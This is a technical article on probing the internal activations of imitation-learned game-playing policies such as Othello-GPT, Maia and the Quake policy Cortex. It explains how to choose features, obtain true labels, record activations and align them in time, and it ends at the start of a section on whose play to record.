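# Probing what imitation-learned game-playing policies represent about the game

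## What a probe of an imitation-learned policy can tell us

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network contains internally. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the numbers it computes, and trains a second, much smaller model to predict a known fact about each input from those numbers. If the small model succeeds on new inputs, the numbers contain information about that fact. Games suit the technique because their rules or software supply the true answer for any position, such as which squares hold a piece, whether a king is in check, or how much health a player has left.

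Networks that learn to play by copying people are trained on what players could observe and what they did next. Nobody labels a queen as attacked or a corridor as a dead end, or rewards the network for working such things out. Experiments can test whether it works them out anyway, but a probe gives only part of the answer.

### Policies that copy players

A policy is a network that takes what a player can observe, $o$, and returns a probability for each possible action $a$, written $\pi(a \mid o)$. The actions are moves in chess, or key presses and mouse movements in a shooter. Behavioural cloning, the form of imitation learning discussed here, trains a policy by supervised learning on recordings of demonstrators. The idea is decades old. *Cortex* (Malyshau, 2026), a study of a policy for the shooter Quake, names the self-steering vehicle network ALVINN as an early example.

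For each recorded pair of observation and action, training assigns a loss, the negative log-probability of what the demonstrator did:

$$L = -\log \pi(a \mid o)$$

Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. If the policy gave the human's move a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at 0.05, it is about 3.0. Cortex applies this loss separately to each of 36 keys and buttons, and uses a distance-based loss for the mouse. The formula includes neither the true state of the game nor the quality of the move, so a demonstrator's blunder counts as the right answer. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) frames the aim of its chess policy, Maia, as a question: "What move will a human play?" Ordinary chess engines instead look for the move that should be played.

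### Reading a fact off the activations

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and a new disc flips any line of opposing discs that it traps against another disc of its own colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on game transcripts to predict the next move from only the list of moves so far. If Black plays F3 and traps a white disc on F4 against a black disc on F5, the disc on F4 turns black, but the list gains only the entry F3, which doesn't record the change. Does the network represent F4's new colour anyway?

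A network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers at an internal layer for one particular input are the activations. Othello-GPT is a transformer, the design behind current language models, and in a transformer every item of the input has a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

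Here $x_l$ is the vector that reaches layer $l$, and $f_l$ is that layer's update, which can also depend on the vectors of other items. Because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, information that an early layer adds can remain readable many layers later. At the end, a policy head, usually a single layer of weighted sums, computes a score for every action from the last vector, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

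To look for the colour of F4, the researcher runs the policy over many recorded games. After each move she saves the vector $h$ from one layer together with the true state of F4: black, white or empty. The probe is then a small classifier,

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

which gives a probability for each of the three answers. Othello-GPT's vectors hold 512 numbers, so $W$ has 512 weights per answer. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, and the policy itself stays frozen. This is a linear probe, since the score for each answer is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. A nonlinear probe puts a small hidden layer in between. It can pick up more, at the risk of doing some of the work that the researcher then credits to the policy.

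Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared linear probes to thermometers because one can place them at many points in a network and take readings without disturbing it. They probed networks that recognise images. In one deep network, ResNet-50, a probe for the correct label was wrong on 99% of held-out images at the input and 31% at the last block they tested, and the error fell at almost every block in between. A parallel line of work on linguistic questions began at about the same time. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, traces it to two 2015 studies of word vectors.

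Much of the game-specific method came from work on systems that learn by playing against themselves. McGrath and colleagues probed DeepMind's AlphaZero for human chess concepts to find which ones it represents, at which layer, and when in training they appear. Forde and colleagues probed an AlphaZero agent for the board game Hex. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022), Tomlin, He and Klein probed both an imitation policy and a reinforcement-learned policy for Go. *Maia-2* (2024) applied linear probes to a chess policy that predicts human moves at a stated skill level. In all these studies, a program computes labels from the position, and the researchers fit probes to the network's layers and compare the scores.

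The same probing method can easily be applied to imitation-learned policies, but the results can't be interpreted in the same way. Self-play rewards winning, and overlooking a threat to the queen loses games, so training pushes the network towards representing that threat. In imitation learning, representing the threat lowers the loss only as far as it helps predict human moves, and people overlook threats too.

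A probe can therefore detect a feature in an imitation policy for different reasons. The feature may help the policy predict moves. In Othello, for example, the colours of the discs decide which moves are legal, so a policy that tracks them will predict better. The feature may also be left over from the input, as a queen's position is for at least a few layers in a policy that receives the whole chessboard. Or the probe may be detecting something else that correlates with the feature. Tomlin and colleagues found a likely case of this when they trained probes to predict which words a Go teacher would use about a position. They included everyday words as a control, and one of these, "opponents", scored 0.85 or more in both networks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neither network is likely to contain a feature for that word. The probable explanation, which they also give, is that teachers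 use it in positions where real Go concepts also apply.

A probe can detect a property even if the property is not useful for the training task. Belinkov reports an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained language models on data where some property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

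### Decodable, computed, used

People draw three conclusions from a high probe score, and each needs different evidence: that the feature can be decoded from the activations, that the network computed it, and that the policy uses it.

Decodability is the weakest of them and the only one that a probe establishes by itself. The evidence is a score on games that the probe never trained on, set against what blind guessing would achieve. In the Othello data of Li and colleagues, always answering "empty" is right 53% of the time, so a probe at 60% has found rather little. The researcher must also rule out that the probe memorised its training examples. Hewitt and Liang, whose work Belinkov reviews, tested for this by giving probes randomised labels to learn, and found nonlinear probes much more prone to memorising than linear ones. (A low score is harder to interpret. The feature may be absent,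 or present in a form that this kind of probe cannot read.)

To say that the network computed a feature is to say that the feature is easier to read from the activations than it was from the input. "Easier" has to be the criterion, because no layer can add information. If $X$ is the fact, $Y$ the input and $Z$ the activations computed from that input, then the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, says that

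$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of raw hexadecimal data. The printout holds more information, but only the photograph would get anyone to run in time.

In Othello, how much a probe's accuracy reveals about a network depends heavily on which feature the probe predicts. A disc never leaves the board once placed, so the square F4 is occupied exactly when F4 appears in the list of moves, and a weighted sum over the list can check that. The disc's colour depends on interactions among many moves, and in general no weighted sum over the list can determine it. We would therefore learn almost nothing about what the network had computed from a linear probe that scored 99% on occupancy, but the same score on colour would be informative.

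The obvious control is to train the same kind of probe on the raw input. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) did this for language models playing strategic games, using a linear predictor trained on the game's observable features instead of the model's activations. This predictor scored almost as well as the activation probe on the opponent's strategy, so the observable features alone can explain most of the probe's score there. On the opponent's type and the game's Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own), the predictor stayed at chance while the activation probe did much better.

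Even if a probe does better on a layer's activations than on the raw input, training may not be the reason. Layers with random weights mix their inputs in nonlinear ways, and some of the mixtures happen to be useful. On a standard handwritten-digit recognition task, Alain and Bengio found that a probe's error fell from 8% on the raw input to 2% on the activations of an untrained network. So the claim that a policy learned to compute a feature needs a second comparison, between the trained network and the same architecture before training.

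A policy uses a feature if changing the feature inside the network causes the policy's actions to change in the expected way. No probe score, however high, can show this, because the probe and the policy never interact. As Belinkov points out, the task the policy was trained for plays no part in the experiment once the researcher has extracted the activations. Freeborn (2026) makes the same distinction in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, a philosophical account that takes Othello-GPT as one of its cases. Probes mainly support the claim that information is present, while interventions, which are deliberate edits to the activations, support the claim that behaviour depends on it. Li and colleagues ran both kinds of test on Othello-GPT.

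Models do not always use the information that a probe can decode. Among the language-model studies that Belinkov reviews, one removed decodable grammatical properties from the activations and found that performance did not necessarily drop much, while another used a probe to adjust the activations and improved the model's grammar. In chess, *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) found that probes for 172 concepts stayed near 96% accuracy whatever skill level Maia-2 was set to imitate, while its rate of best moves rose from 14% in the lowest band to 89% in the highest. The study used positions selected because the move improves with the skill setting, which guarantees a rise in best moves but does not explain the steady probe accuracy. That steady accuracy means that a policy can carry much the same decodable information whether it plays well or badly.

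### What the policy receives as input

How strongly a probe's score supports any of these claims depends on the policy's input. For example, probes of three policies might all locate an opposing piece or player with 95% accuracy.

Some policies, such as Othello-GPT, receive only a transcript of moves, not the board. In Othello and chess, the moves fully determine the board, so a probe could in principle recover it perfectly, but only if the network or the probe applies the rules move by move. If the probe is too simple to do this and scores much lower on an untrained copy of the network, a high score on the trained network shows that training has produced some form of board tracking.

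If the policy receives the whole board, as Maia and Maia-2 do, the same 95% is almost worthless, because the location of every piece was in the input. It is more informative to probe for features that the network has to work out, such as whether a piece is under threat, and to check that the probe does better on the network's activations than on the raw board. The exact contents of the input also matter. The imitation policy that Tomlin and colleagues probed receives the stones already sorted by colour and by liberties, the empty points next to a group. The opponent can capture a group with one liberty left on the next move, so the input effectively encodes the threat. They probed the raw board as well as every layer, and the patterns that simple rules can detect were easiest to decode from the early layers.

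Probe results are hardest to interpret when the policy's input is screen pixels. Cortex receives four frames spanning 300 milliseconds, with no map or coordinates. The frames contain any opponent in plain view, spread over thousands of pixels, and the player's own location, to the extent that it can be inferred from the walls. A linear probe on raw pixels would probably find neither, so a good score from a probe inside the policy would point to real visual computation. But that computation may not come from imitation, because Cortex processes the screen through DINOv3, an image network with 28.7 million parameters that Malyshau took ready-made and kept frozen. Imitation trained only the 11 million parameters stacked on top. Anyone probing Cortex would have to compare the activations of that upper part with DINOv3's output, since a feature that can be read equally well from both did not come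 from training on the Quake recordings.

The pixels also omit part of the game state. An enemy who stepped behind a wall two seconds ago appears in none of the four frames, and Cortex retains nothing from earlier ones. A probe might still predict that enemy better than chance, because certain rooms usually have someone in them. We could not tell from the score alone whether the prediction relied on this correlation between scenery and enemies or on memory.

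## Choosing features and obtaining true labels

What a probe can show depends largely on which feature the researcher chooses. A useful feature varies from sample to sample, has a true value that the researcher can obtain, and is not already in the policy's input in a form the probe can read. It should also plausibly affect what players do, because otherwise we would not expect an imitation policy to represent it.

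Variation is the easiest of these to check. If a door is open in 98% of samples, always guessing "open" is right 98% of the time, and a probe has almost no room to do better. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) probed image networks for the state of Atari games and dropped every variable with an entropy below 0.6. Entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of samples with value $i$, and it is low when one value dominates. If entropy is measured in bits, this cut-off removes any yes-or-no feature whose rarer answer makes up less than about 15% of samples.

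### How a feature relates to the input

A linear probe can read some features directly from the screen. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) fitted the same linear probes to raw pixels and to world models, networks that predict a game's next frames instead of choosing actions. In Breakout, where the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks, the raw pixels gave an $R^2$ of 0.999 for the paddle's position. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 is the score for always guessing the average, and anything worse is negative. A probe that recovers the paddle's position from a Breakout policy therefore recovers only information that was already available from the screen.

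The probe on raw pixels scored −1.31 for the ball's horizontal position, against 0.85 for the probe on the better of the two world models. A person can see both the ball and the paddle, but the ball is small and can be almost anywhere, which is probably why a weighted sum of pixels could not recover its position. "Directly visible" should therefore mean that the probe can recover the feature from the input, which can be tested by training the probe on the input itself.

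For a visible feature, a low score is more interesting than a high one. It means the layer has dropped or recoded the information, which in an imitation policy would suggest that the players' actions depend little on it. Visible features also help catch mistakes. If a probe can't recover the paddle's position from the first layer, the recording probably has a bug.

The same is largely true of simple functions of the input. In chess, the material balance (the total value of White's pieces minus Black's) is a weighted sum over the board, so a linear probe on the board itself always gets it right. A high score on the policy's activations therefore tells us little more, while a low score again means that the policy has dropped or recoded the information. Even an untrained network passes some features along. Anand and colleagues scored their probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's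 answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. On an untrained network, the probes averaged 0.58 for scores, clocks and lives, but only 0.19 for small objects such as balls and missiles. Always guessing the most common value gave 0.13 and 0.14, respectively.

Features that are hard to compute from the input give the best evidence that the policy does some computation of its own. For example, the board determines whether a king is in check, but a rook on the king's file gives check only if every square between them is empty, and no weighted sum over the pieces can express that condition in general. A high probe score on such a feature is strong evidence, provided that the probe fails on both the raw board and an untrained copy of the policy. A low score is as ambiguous for these features as for any others.

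Other features are hidden from the player at the moment of acting but can be inferred from the history of the game. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, took 200 yes-or-no features from the engine of Quake III Arena, including whether the agent had seen its teammate recently and whether it would soon be in the opponent's base. Their agent has a memory and was trained by reinforcement learning. A linear probe on this agent detected when both flags were away from their bases with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.70 for a simpler agent trained by self-play.

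A high score on a hidden feature suggests memory, as long as a probe on the current screen alone does clearly worse. We would expect a low score from a policy that retains nothing. Features about the near future need more caution, because they depend on what the policy is about to do. A probe may predict "will soon be in the base" just by detecting that the policy is about to walk through the door.

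Finally, some features stay constant through an episode, such as the map or the players' skill. Skill matters to an imitation policy because strong and weak players choose different moves. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers to predict the next character in transcripts of 16 million human games, then probed them for White's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. The average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for an untrained network. Most of the games lay between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle was usually close. Karvonen then used the probe only to separate players below 1550 from players above 2050. This showed a much clearer difference, with 90.5% accuracy on the larger trained network and 69.3% on an untrained one.

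If a feature stays constant throughout an episode, as player skill does, a high probe score can mean that the policy infers the feature from the play, or only that the probe has learned to recognise particular episodes. Ten thousand frames from one game have only one skill label between them, so the number of episodes matters far more than the number of frames. With few episodes, even a low score is weak evidence that the policy doesn't represent the feature, because the probe has had hardly any distinct examples to learn from.

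### Where the labels come from

For board games, a rules library is the best source of true labels. It replays the moves and returns the exact position, legal moves and checks. Errors arise when researchers write their own rules for less precisely defined concepts. For example, Tomlin and colleagues counted four adjacent stones of one colour in a row as a wall in Go, and they acknowledge that such definitions may not match players' intuitions.

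Video games seldom come with ready-made labels. The emulator that most Atari research uses does not report where objects are, and the Farama Foundation, which hosts its documentation, points users to labels that Anand and colleagues made from the console's memory. The Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of memory. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) explain in *The Arcade Learning Environment* that these bytes must hold everything from the locations of objects to timers and health. To find out which byte holds what, Anand and colleagues consulted disassemblies, which are game programs translated back into readable instructions, with comments added by enthusiasts. They identified 308 variables in 22 games, including the ghosts' coordinates in Ms. Pac-Man and the room number in Montezuma's Revenge.

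Memory labels can go wrong in several ways:

- **Offsets and gaps.** *Boosting Object Representation Learning via Motion and Object Continuity* (2022) reports that some of these positions have unknown offsets from the screen, and that positions for some stationary objects are missing. A constant offset is harmless to a linear probe, whose constant term absorbs it, but a varying one adds error.
- **Shared bytes.** Programmers often packed values into 4 bits, half a byte. A probe trained on the whole byte may then have to predict two unrelated quantities at once.
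- **Copies.** According to *HackAtari* (2024), a work on modifying Atari games through their memory, some properties occupy several memory cells, and the program may ignore one of them and overwrite it at the next step. Writing a new value into a cell and watching the screen is a good way to find the one that counts.
- **State held elsewhere.** In games played with a paddle controller, the memory does not fully specify the state. *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (2021) adds the controller's current position.

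A value read from memory may also be one frame ahead of or behind the screen, because a program can update an object's position at one point in its cycle and draw the object at another. If the ball moves three pixels per frame, a one-frame offset makes the label wrong by three pixels. The researcher can find the offset by stepping through a few seconds of play and comparing the value with the picture, then shift the labels to correct it.

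Stale values are a more serious problem. When an enemy dies, the program may stop drawing it but leave its last coordinates in memory. The label then gives a position for an enemy that no longer exists, and when the probe fails to predict that position, the policy seems not to represent where enemies are. The remedy is to use one label for whether an object is present and another for its position, and to use the position label only in samples where the object is present.

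A researcher who has the game's source code can avoid much of this by adding a read-only channel to the engine that reports chosen variables without affecting play. The values are exact, but they may include facts that no player could know. In *Learning Task-Independent Game State Representations from Unlabeled Images*, Trivedi, Makantasis and colleagues (2022) tried to choose variables that a viewer could see or easily infer, but their football data gives the position and direction of all 22 players, some of whom are off screen in any given frame. A poor score on those players may be due more to what the camera leaves out than to the network.

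Absent objects remain a problem even when the game engine supplies the labels. In the driving simulator that Trivedi and colleagues used, the distance to the nearest car in the left lane has no value when there is no such car. Because some variables were often missing, they collected about 20,000 labelled test frames for this simulator, twice as many as for the other games.

A chess engine's evaluation only estimates who stands better, and the estimate changes with the engine's version and search depth, so a researcher should fix and record both. For positions with very few pieces, precomputed tables give the exact result. A low probe score may mean only that the policy evaluates positions differently from the engine, which is to be expected of a policy that copies amateurs. Human commentary is even noisier, because commentators mention things that did not happen and leave out what is obvious.

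### The form of a label

The same fact can be easy or impossible for a linear probe to read, depending on how the researcher writes it down. Take the colour of a disc in Othello. Suppose that a network represents $m$, which is +1 if the disc belongs to the side to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and also $s$, which is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when $m$ and $s$ are equal, so the two together determine its colour. A linear probe for "black" would need a score

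$$w_1 m + w_2 s + b$$

that is positive when the disc is black and negative when it is white. The two black cases require $w_1 + w_2 + b > 0$ and $-w_1 - w_2 + b > 0$, and adding them gives $b > 0$. The two white cases require $w_1 - w_2 + b < 0$ and $-w_1 + w_2 + b < 0$, which give $b < 0$. No choice of weights satisfies all four.

Linear probes for black and white discs did poorly on Othello-GPT until Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, switched to labelling discs "mine" or "yours" relative to the player to move. With hindsight, the player-relative label was the natural one. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. In chess, Karvonen fitted one set of 64 probes, one per square,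 for White's moves and another for Black's. The side to move never changes within a set, so labelling pieces by colour is equivalent to labelling them by player.

Coordinates raise the same issue. Suppose an enemy is $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ away from the player along the map's axes, and the player faces in direction $\theta$, measured anticlockwise from the x-axis. From the player's point of view, the enemy is this far ahead and this far to the left:

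$$\text{ahead} = \Delta x \cos\theta + \Delta y \sin\theta$$

$$\text{left} = -\Delta x \sin\theta + \Delta y \cos\theta$$

Both formulas multiply the enemy's offset by a function of the heading, so a weighted sum of offset and heading cannot reproduce them. A policy that works from the screen is more likely to represent "ahead and to the left" than "north-east", so player-centred labels are the better first guess. For the shooter Doom, Trivedi and colleagues labelled the nearest enemy in each of the left, middle and right parts of the screen by the on-screen position and size of the box around it.

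Angles wrap around, so headings of 359° and 1° are almost the same direction, but a probe that predicts one when the answer is the other has a numerical error of 358°. The usual solution is to predict $\sin\theta$ and $\cos\theta$ separately, since both change smoothly through north, and recover the angle from the pair. Distance may also benefit from a transformation. An object's height on the screen is roughly proportional to $1/d$, where $d$ is its distance, so a linear probe may do better on $1/d$ than on $d$.

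Numeric labels can also be treated as classes. Anand and colleagues treated each byte as one of 256 unrelated values, so predicting 88 when the answer is 87 is as wrong as any other error. Zhang used the same kind of memory label but predicted positions as quantities, which gives credit for near misses.

### An example: labels for Cortex

The Quake policy Cortex is a convenient example because its test environment already supplies several labels. A read-only channel in the engine exports the player's pose, health and kills, and the end of the level. The policy receives none of this data. The trained part of Cortex is a six-layer transformer with 384-dimensional vectors, and it chooses keys and mouse movements ten times a second. The design below is only an illustration, because Malyshau did not report a probing experiment.

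| Feature | Label | Source | Relation to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Health points, as a number | Exported | Visible, if the captured screen includes the status bar |
| Position | Map coordinates x, y and z, with a separate probe for each map | Exported with the pose | Hard function of the frames |
| Heading | Sine and cosine of the direction faced | The pose, if it includes the view direction | Hard function of the frames |
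| Distance to the nearest enemy | Whether a living enemy is in view; if so, 1/distance to the nearest | Needs an addition to the channel | Hard function of the frames |
| Door open | Yes or no, for one particular door | Needs an addition to the channel | Visible when the door is on screen, otherwise hidden |
| Map | Name of the level | Known when the level loads | Constant through an episode |

Health could be hard to read from the policy's input even when it is obvious on the screen. DINOv3, the frozen image network that feeds Cortex, divides each frame into 1,000 patches, but Cortex receives the vectors for only 40 of them, plus one summary vector. The digits on the status bar may fall between the sampled patches, although each vector also carries some information about the area around its patch.

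Position needs a separate probe for each map because the same coordinates refer to unrelated places on different maps, such as x = 480 and y = −352, where the player starts the first level, E1M1. Even within E1M1, the probe's score may be limited because Malyshau describes the textures as visually repetitive and two corridors can look alike.

The data already exported is a poor source of labels for whether the door is open. Malyshau measures progress by whether the player comes within 128 units of landmarks such as the first doors and the room with the button, and cautions that this is not a record of button presses. This is a sensible measure of progress, but if "door open" really means "the player has got past the door", a probe can score perfectly by reading only the player's position.

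The exported kill count could serve as a control. Cortex receives only 300 milliseconds of play, so it can't keep a running total of kills, and a probe that predicts the total must rely on cues such as how far the player has progressed through the level. The probe's score would give some idea of how much can be predicted from the scenery alone.

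## Recording activations during play and pairing them with the game state

Collecting the activation-label pairs used to train a probe is mostly bookkeeping, but errors are easy to miss because a probe trained on slightly wrong pairs still gets a plausible score.

### One record per decision

The researcher first freezes the policy's weights and switches the network to evaluation mode, which turns off any randomness that it needed only in training. She then attaches a hook to the layer of interest. A hook is a small function that receives the layer's output every time the layer runs, and here it only copies that output. Then the policy plays, and the program writes one record per decision:

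```
freeze(policy)
saved = attach_hook(policy, site="after block 3")

for episode, seed in enumerate(seeds):
    set_random_seed(seed)
    obs = game.reset()
    policy.clear_memory()
    for step in range(max_steps):
        label  = game.read_state()    # the state that obs shows
        probs  = policy(obs)          # the hook fills "saved"
        action = sample(probs)
        write(key=(source, episode, step), seed=seed,
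              observation=obs, activation=copy(saved),
              action=action, label=label)
        obs = game.advance(action)
        if game.over(): break
```

The program has to read the label before it advances the game; otherwise, every label would describe the state after the action. The field `source` records who was playing. The seed matters because Cortex, the Quake policy, samples its key presses from its predicted probabilities, so two games from the same start soon differ. If the game is also repeatable, the seed lets the researcher replay an episode later to add a feature she forgot. The recorded action should be the one the game executed, since Cortex's interface removes keys the game does not allow.

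The same loop works on recorded play, except that the next observation comes from the recording and the program discards the policy's action. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, passed 300 demonstrations through π0.5, a policy that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. At each step they saved every layer's activations and a label for how much of the task remained. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) describes storing each episode whole, with the simulator's state alongside the activations. Storing whole episodes is useful because checks on timing need the neighbouring steps.

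### Which activations to save

Researchers usually record a transformer's activations from the residual stream after each block. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) recorded the stream at nine points in an eight-block Othello network, before the first block and after each block, and fitted probes on about 1.2 million pairs of activations and game states. Recording before the first block is useful because the stream there holds the input as the network first encodes it, so a probe at that point gives a baseline for the later ones.

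A block usually adds to the stream twice. Attention, which moves information between items of the input, adds $a_l$, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each item separately, adds $m_l$:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + a_l + m_l$$

Hooks on $a_l$ and $m_l$ can show where a feature enters the stream, but they are poor places to check whether the policy represents it. If attention in block 2 adds an enemy's location to the stream, block 5 need not add it again. A probe on what block 5 adds may then find nothing, even though the stream still contains the location.

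The researcher must also choose which input items, called tokens, to save vectors for. A natural choice is the token from which the policy computes its action. In Cortex this is the newest frame's summary token, and after the last block the other 163 vectors have no effect on the action. In earlier blocks attention can still draw on all of them, so a feature may be in any of them. In the robot policy MolmoAct2, *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) traced the target object's location to several tokens of the written instruction, including function words and sentence boundaries, before it reached the token from which the policy reads it out. A researcher who recorded only one of those tokens could have missed the location.

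A probe's accuracy can differ even between two tokens near the end of the same input. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, probed language-model agents for a hidden counter that they were learning to steer. In one saved version of an agent, the probe's accuracy was 1.00 at the token where the agent chooses its action and 0.80 at the last token of the event log. In another version, the accuracies were 0.54 and 0.81, respectively.

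If a policy consists of several networks, activations can be recorded from any of them. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied SmolVLA, a robot policy in which one network processes images and instructions and another generates movements. Probes recovered the simulator's true state about 4.5 times as well from the second network as from the first.

A recurrent policy carries a state vector from one step to the next. The researcher should save this vector after the update for the current step, because the vector from before the update does not yet include the current observation.

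### What averaging over tokens loses

Saving the vectors for every token takes storage space, and a probe that reads all of them needs many weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore averaged each layer's vectors over the tokens, which is known as mean pooling. This can work well for a feature such as progress through a task, but it can make a probe for the location of a chess piece fail.

Suppose that a chess policy has one vector per square, and that each is the sum of a vector $u$ for whatever stands on the square and a vector $v$ for the square's address. The average over the board is

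$$\bar h = \frac{1}{64}\sum_s u_{\text{piece}(s)} + \frac{1}{64}\sum_s v_s$$

The first term depends only on which pieces are on the board, and the second never changes. Moving a knight from f3 to an empty e5 therefore does not change $\bar h$, so no probe of any kind could recover the knight's square from it. A network may also compute features for particular combinations, such as a knight on e5, and these would survive the averaging. Even so, a probe's failure on pooled activations is not evidence that the policy doesn't represent the knight's location.

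Saving the tokens in their original order means that each token's location can be recovered from its place in the saved array, even when its vector doesn't preserve that information. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier could tell a token's place in the image from the early layers of two image networks, but largely failed on the final layers.

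Some ways of compressing the tokens lose less information. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) used a probe that learns how much weight to give each token of an image. It recovered 92% of the information about which object had which feature, far more than the best nonlinear probe on a single summary token, though such a flexible probe may compute some of these pairings itself rather than read them from the activations. Another option is spatial softmax. *The Temporal Trap* (2025) describes it as treating each feature's map of activations as a probability distribution over the image and returning the average coordinates. This suits a single ball, but with white knights on b1 and g1 it would return a point between the d and e files, where neither knight stands.

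Averaging activations across tokens can also combine information from different moments. π0.5 plans a sequence of movements at once, using 50 action tokens. Grant and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct activations from a few features in a large learned dictionary, and put the reconstructions back into the policy. The robot completed 81% of its tasks when the autoencoder handled each token separately and 3% when it worked on the average, although the averaged version reconstructed its target with an $R^2$ above 0.95. They argue that the average no longer separates approaching an object from handling it or finishing the task.

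The result varied between policies. SmolVLA did equally well either way. Success also collapsed in OpenVLA-OFT, but a different method of putting the activations back prevented this. Some of the drop in success therefore came from overwriting the tokens, not from information missing from the average.

Pooling activations across tokens is a reasonable default for labels that describe the whole input. In *Monkey Jump* (2026), linear probes that predicted which task an input belonged to scored 47–57% on the first token and 82–90% on a token near the end. Pooling added another 1–3 points.

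### Matching activations to the right moment

Cortex's four frames span 300 milliseconds, so its activations contain information about four slightly different game states. Researchers usually take the label from the newest frame. For example, *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (2026) pairs each eight-frame clip with the physical state of its final frame.

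Cortex makes ten decisions a second, so a label one step late is off by 100 milliseconds. At an assumed but plausible running speed of 320 units per second, the player's recorded position would be wrong by 32 units. Taking the label from the oldest of the four frames would triple the error to 96 units.

An error of 32 units would barely change the probe's score. If map positions have a standard deviation of 500 units, the mean squared error rises by only $32^2/500^2$, or 0.4%, of the variance, and $R^2$ falls by about 0.004. The same mistake matters far more for features that change quickly. A player turning at 180° per second turns 18° in one step, which is enough to move an enemy from one part of the screen to another.

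Games normally continue while the policy computes. *RAVEL* (2026), a method for running robot policies in real time, defines the delay as $p = t_a - t_o$, the time of the action minus the time of the observation, and reports that policies succeed more often when they are given the actual delay. A probing study should store both times. It can then use the state at $t_o$ as the label when testing what the policy represents about its observation, and the state at $t_a$ when testing whether the policy anticipates how the game will change during the delay. Malyshau's test environment avoids the delay by pausing Quake until Cortex has chosen an action. The training data still contains an offset, because it pairs each observation with the action interval that begins at the next frame.

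Some policies process each observation independently, so a researcher can run the saved observations through them in any order. Others reuse cached results from earlier steps. P2P-150M, which Malyshau ran for comparison with Cortex, caches its last 200 frames, or ten seconds of play. To reproduce its activations at one step, the researcher must replay the preceding frames in order. *TempoFit* (2026) adds a similar cache to robot policies that normally reset at every step, so the same base model can run with or without cached history.

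The program must clear this memory when a new episode starts, or the first activations will contain traces of the previous game. Even after a reset, the opening steps are unusual because Cortex has no full set of four frames until its fourth decision, and P2P-150M's cache takes ten seconds to fill. The simplest remedy is to leave these steps out of the probe's data, or at least to score them separately.

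NitroGen, the third policy in Malyshau's comparison, produces actions in chunks of 18 and plays them at 60 per second. It therefore computes new activations only once every 300 milliseconds, and one record per computation is enough. If a program copied each activation to all 18 steps and labelled every step with its current state, the last label would describe a moment 283 milliseconds after the observation, by which time a running player would have moved 91 units.

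The opposite problem arises when a network runs several times for one decision. The policy in *Pixels to Play* (2025), by Yue, Green and colleagues, runs once for each part of an action. A hook would capture every run, and the later runs take the earlier parts of the action as input. Each record therefore needs a run number, and the safest run to probe is the first, before the policy has chosen any part of the action.

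### Testing the alignment by shifting the labels

A researcher can check for timing errors with little compute by training a new probe for each shift $k$ from about −5 to 5 steps. Each probe predicts the label $y_{t+k}$ from the activation $h_t$, and the researcher plots the test scores against $k$. The curve should peak at or near $k = 0$ for a feature that the policy can read from the newest frame. If the program stored every label one step late, the correct label for $h_t$ would be in the previous record, so the peak would move to $k = -1$.

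All the probes should use the same activations, which requires dropping the first and last five steps of every episode. Otherwise, shifted labels near the edges would come from another episode, or the probes for larger shifts would have fewer samples. *PAVE* (2026), a training method for robot policies, handles a similar problem by using the last available step whenever a target would fall beyond the end of the episode. That would work poorly here because repeating the final label would make probes for large shifts look more accurate than they are.

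The test is useful only if the feature changes quickly. The score for the player's map will be flat, and the score for position will be nearly flat, because the position one step ago closely predicts the position now. Heading or an enemy's place on the screen should give a sharper peak.

A peak can fall away from zero without a recording error, because the policy may still be using an older frame or may represent what is about to happen. The second is likely for heading, since the policy is choosing the mouse movement that will produce the next heading. Running the same test on the newest input frame helps distinguish a recording error from these effects. If that curve also peaks at −1, the recording is probably at fault. If it peaks at zero and only the later layers differ, the shift more likely comes from the policy. As with values read from a console's memory, the labels are easiest to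 compare with the pictures around an abrupt event such as a respawn.

### Whose play to record

The game states can come from human recordings, the policy's own play or random actions. Probe scores may differ between these sources even when the weights and the recording hook are the same.

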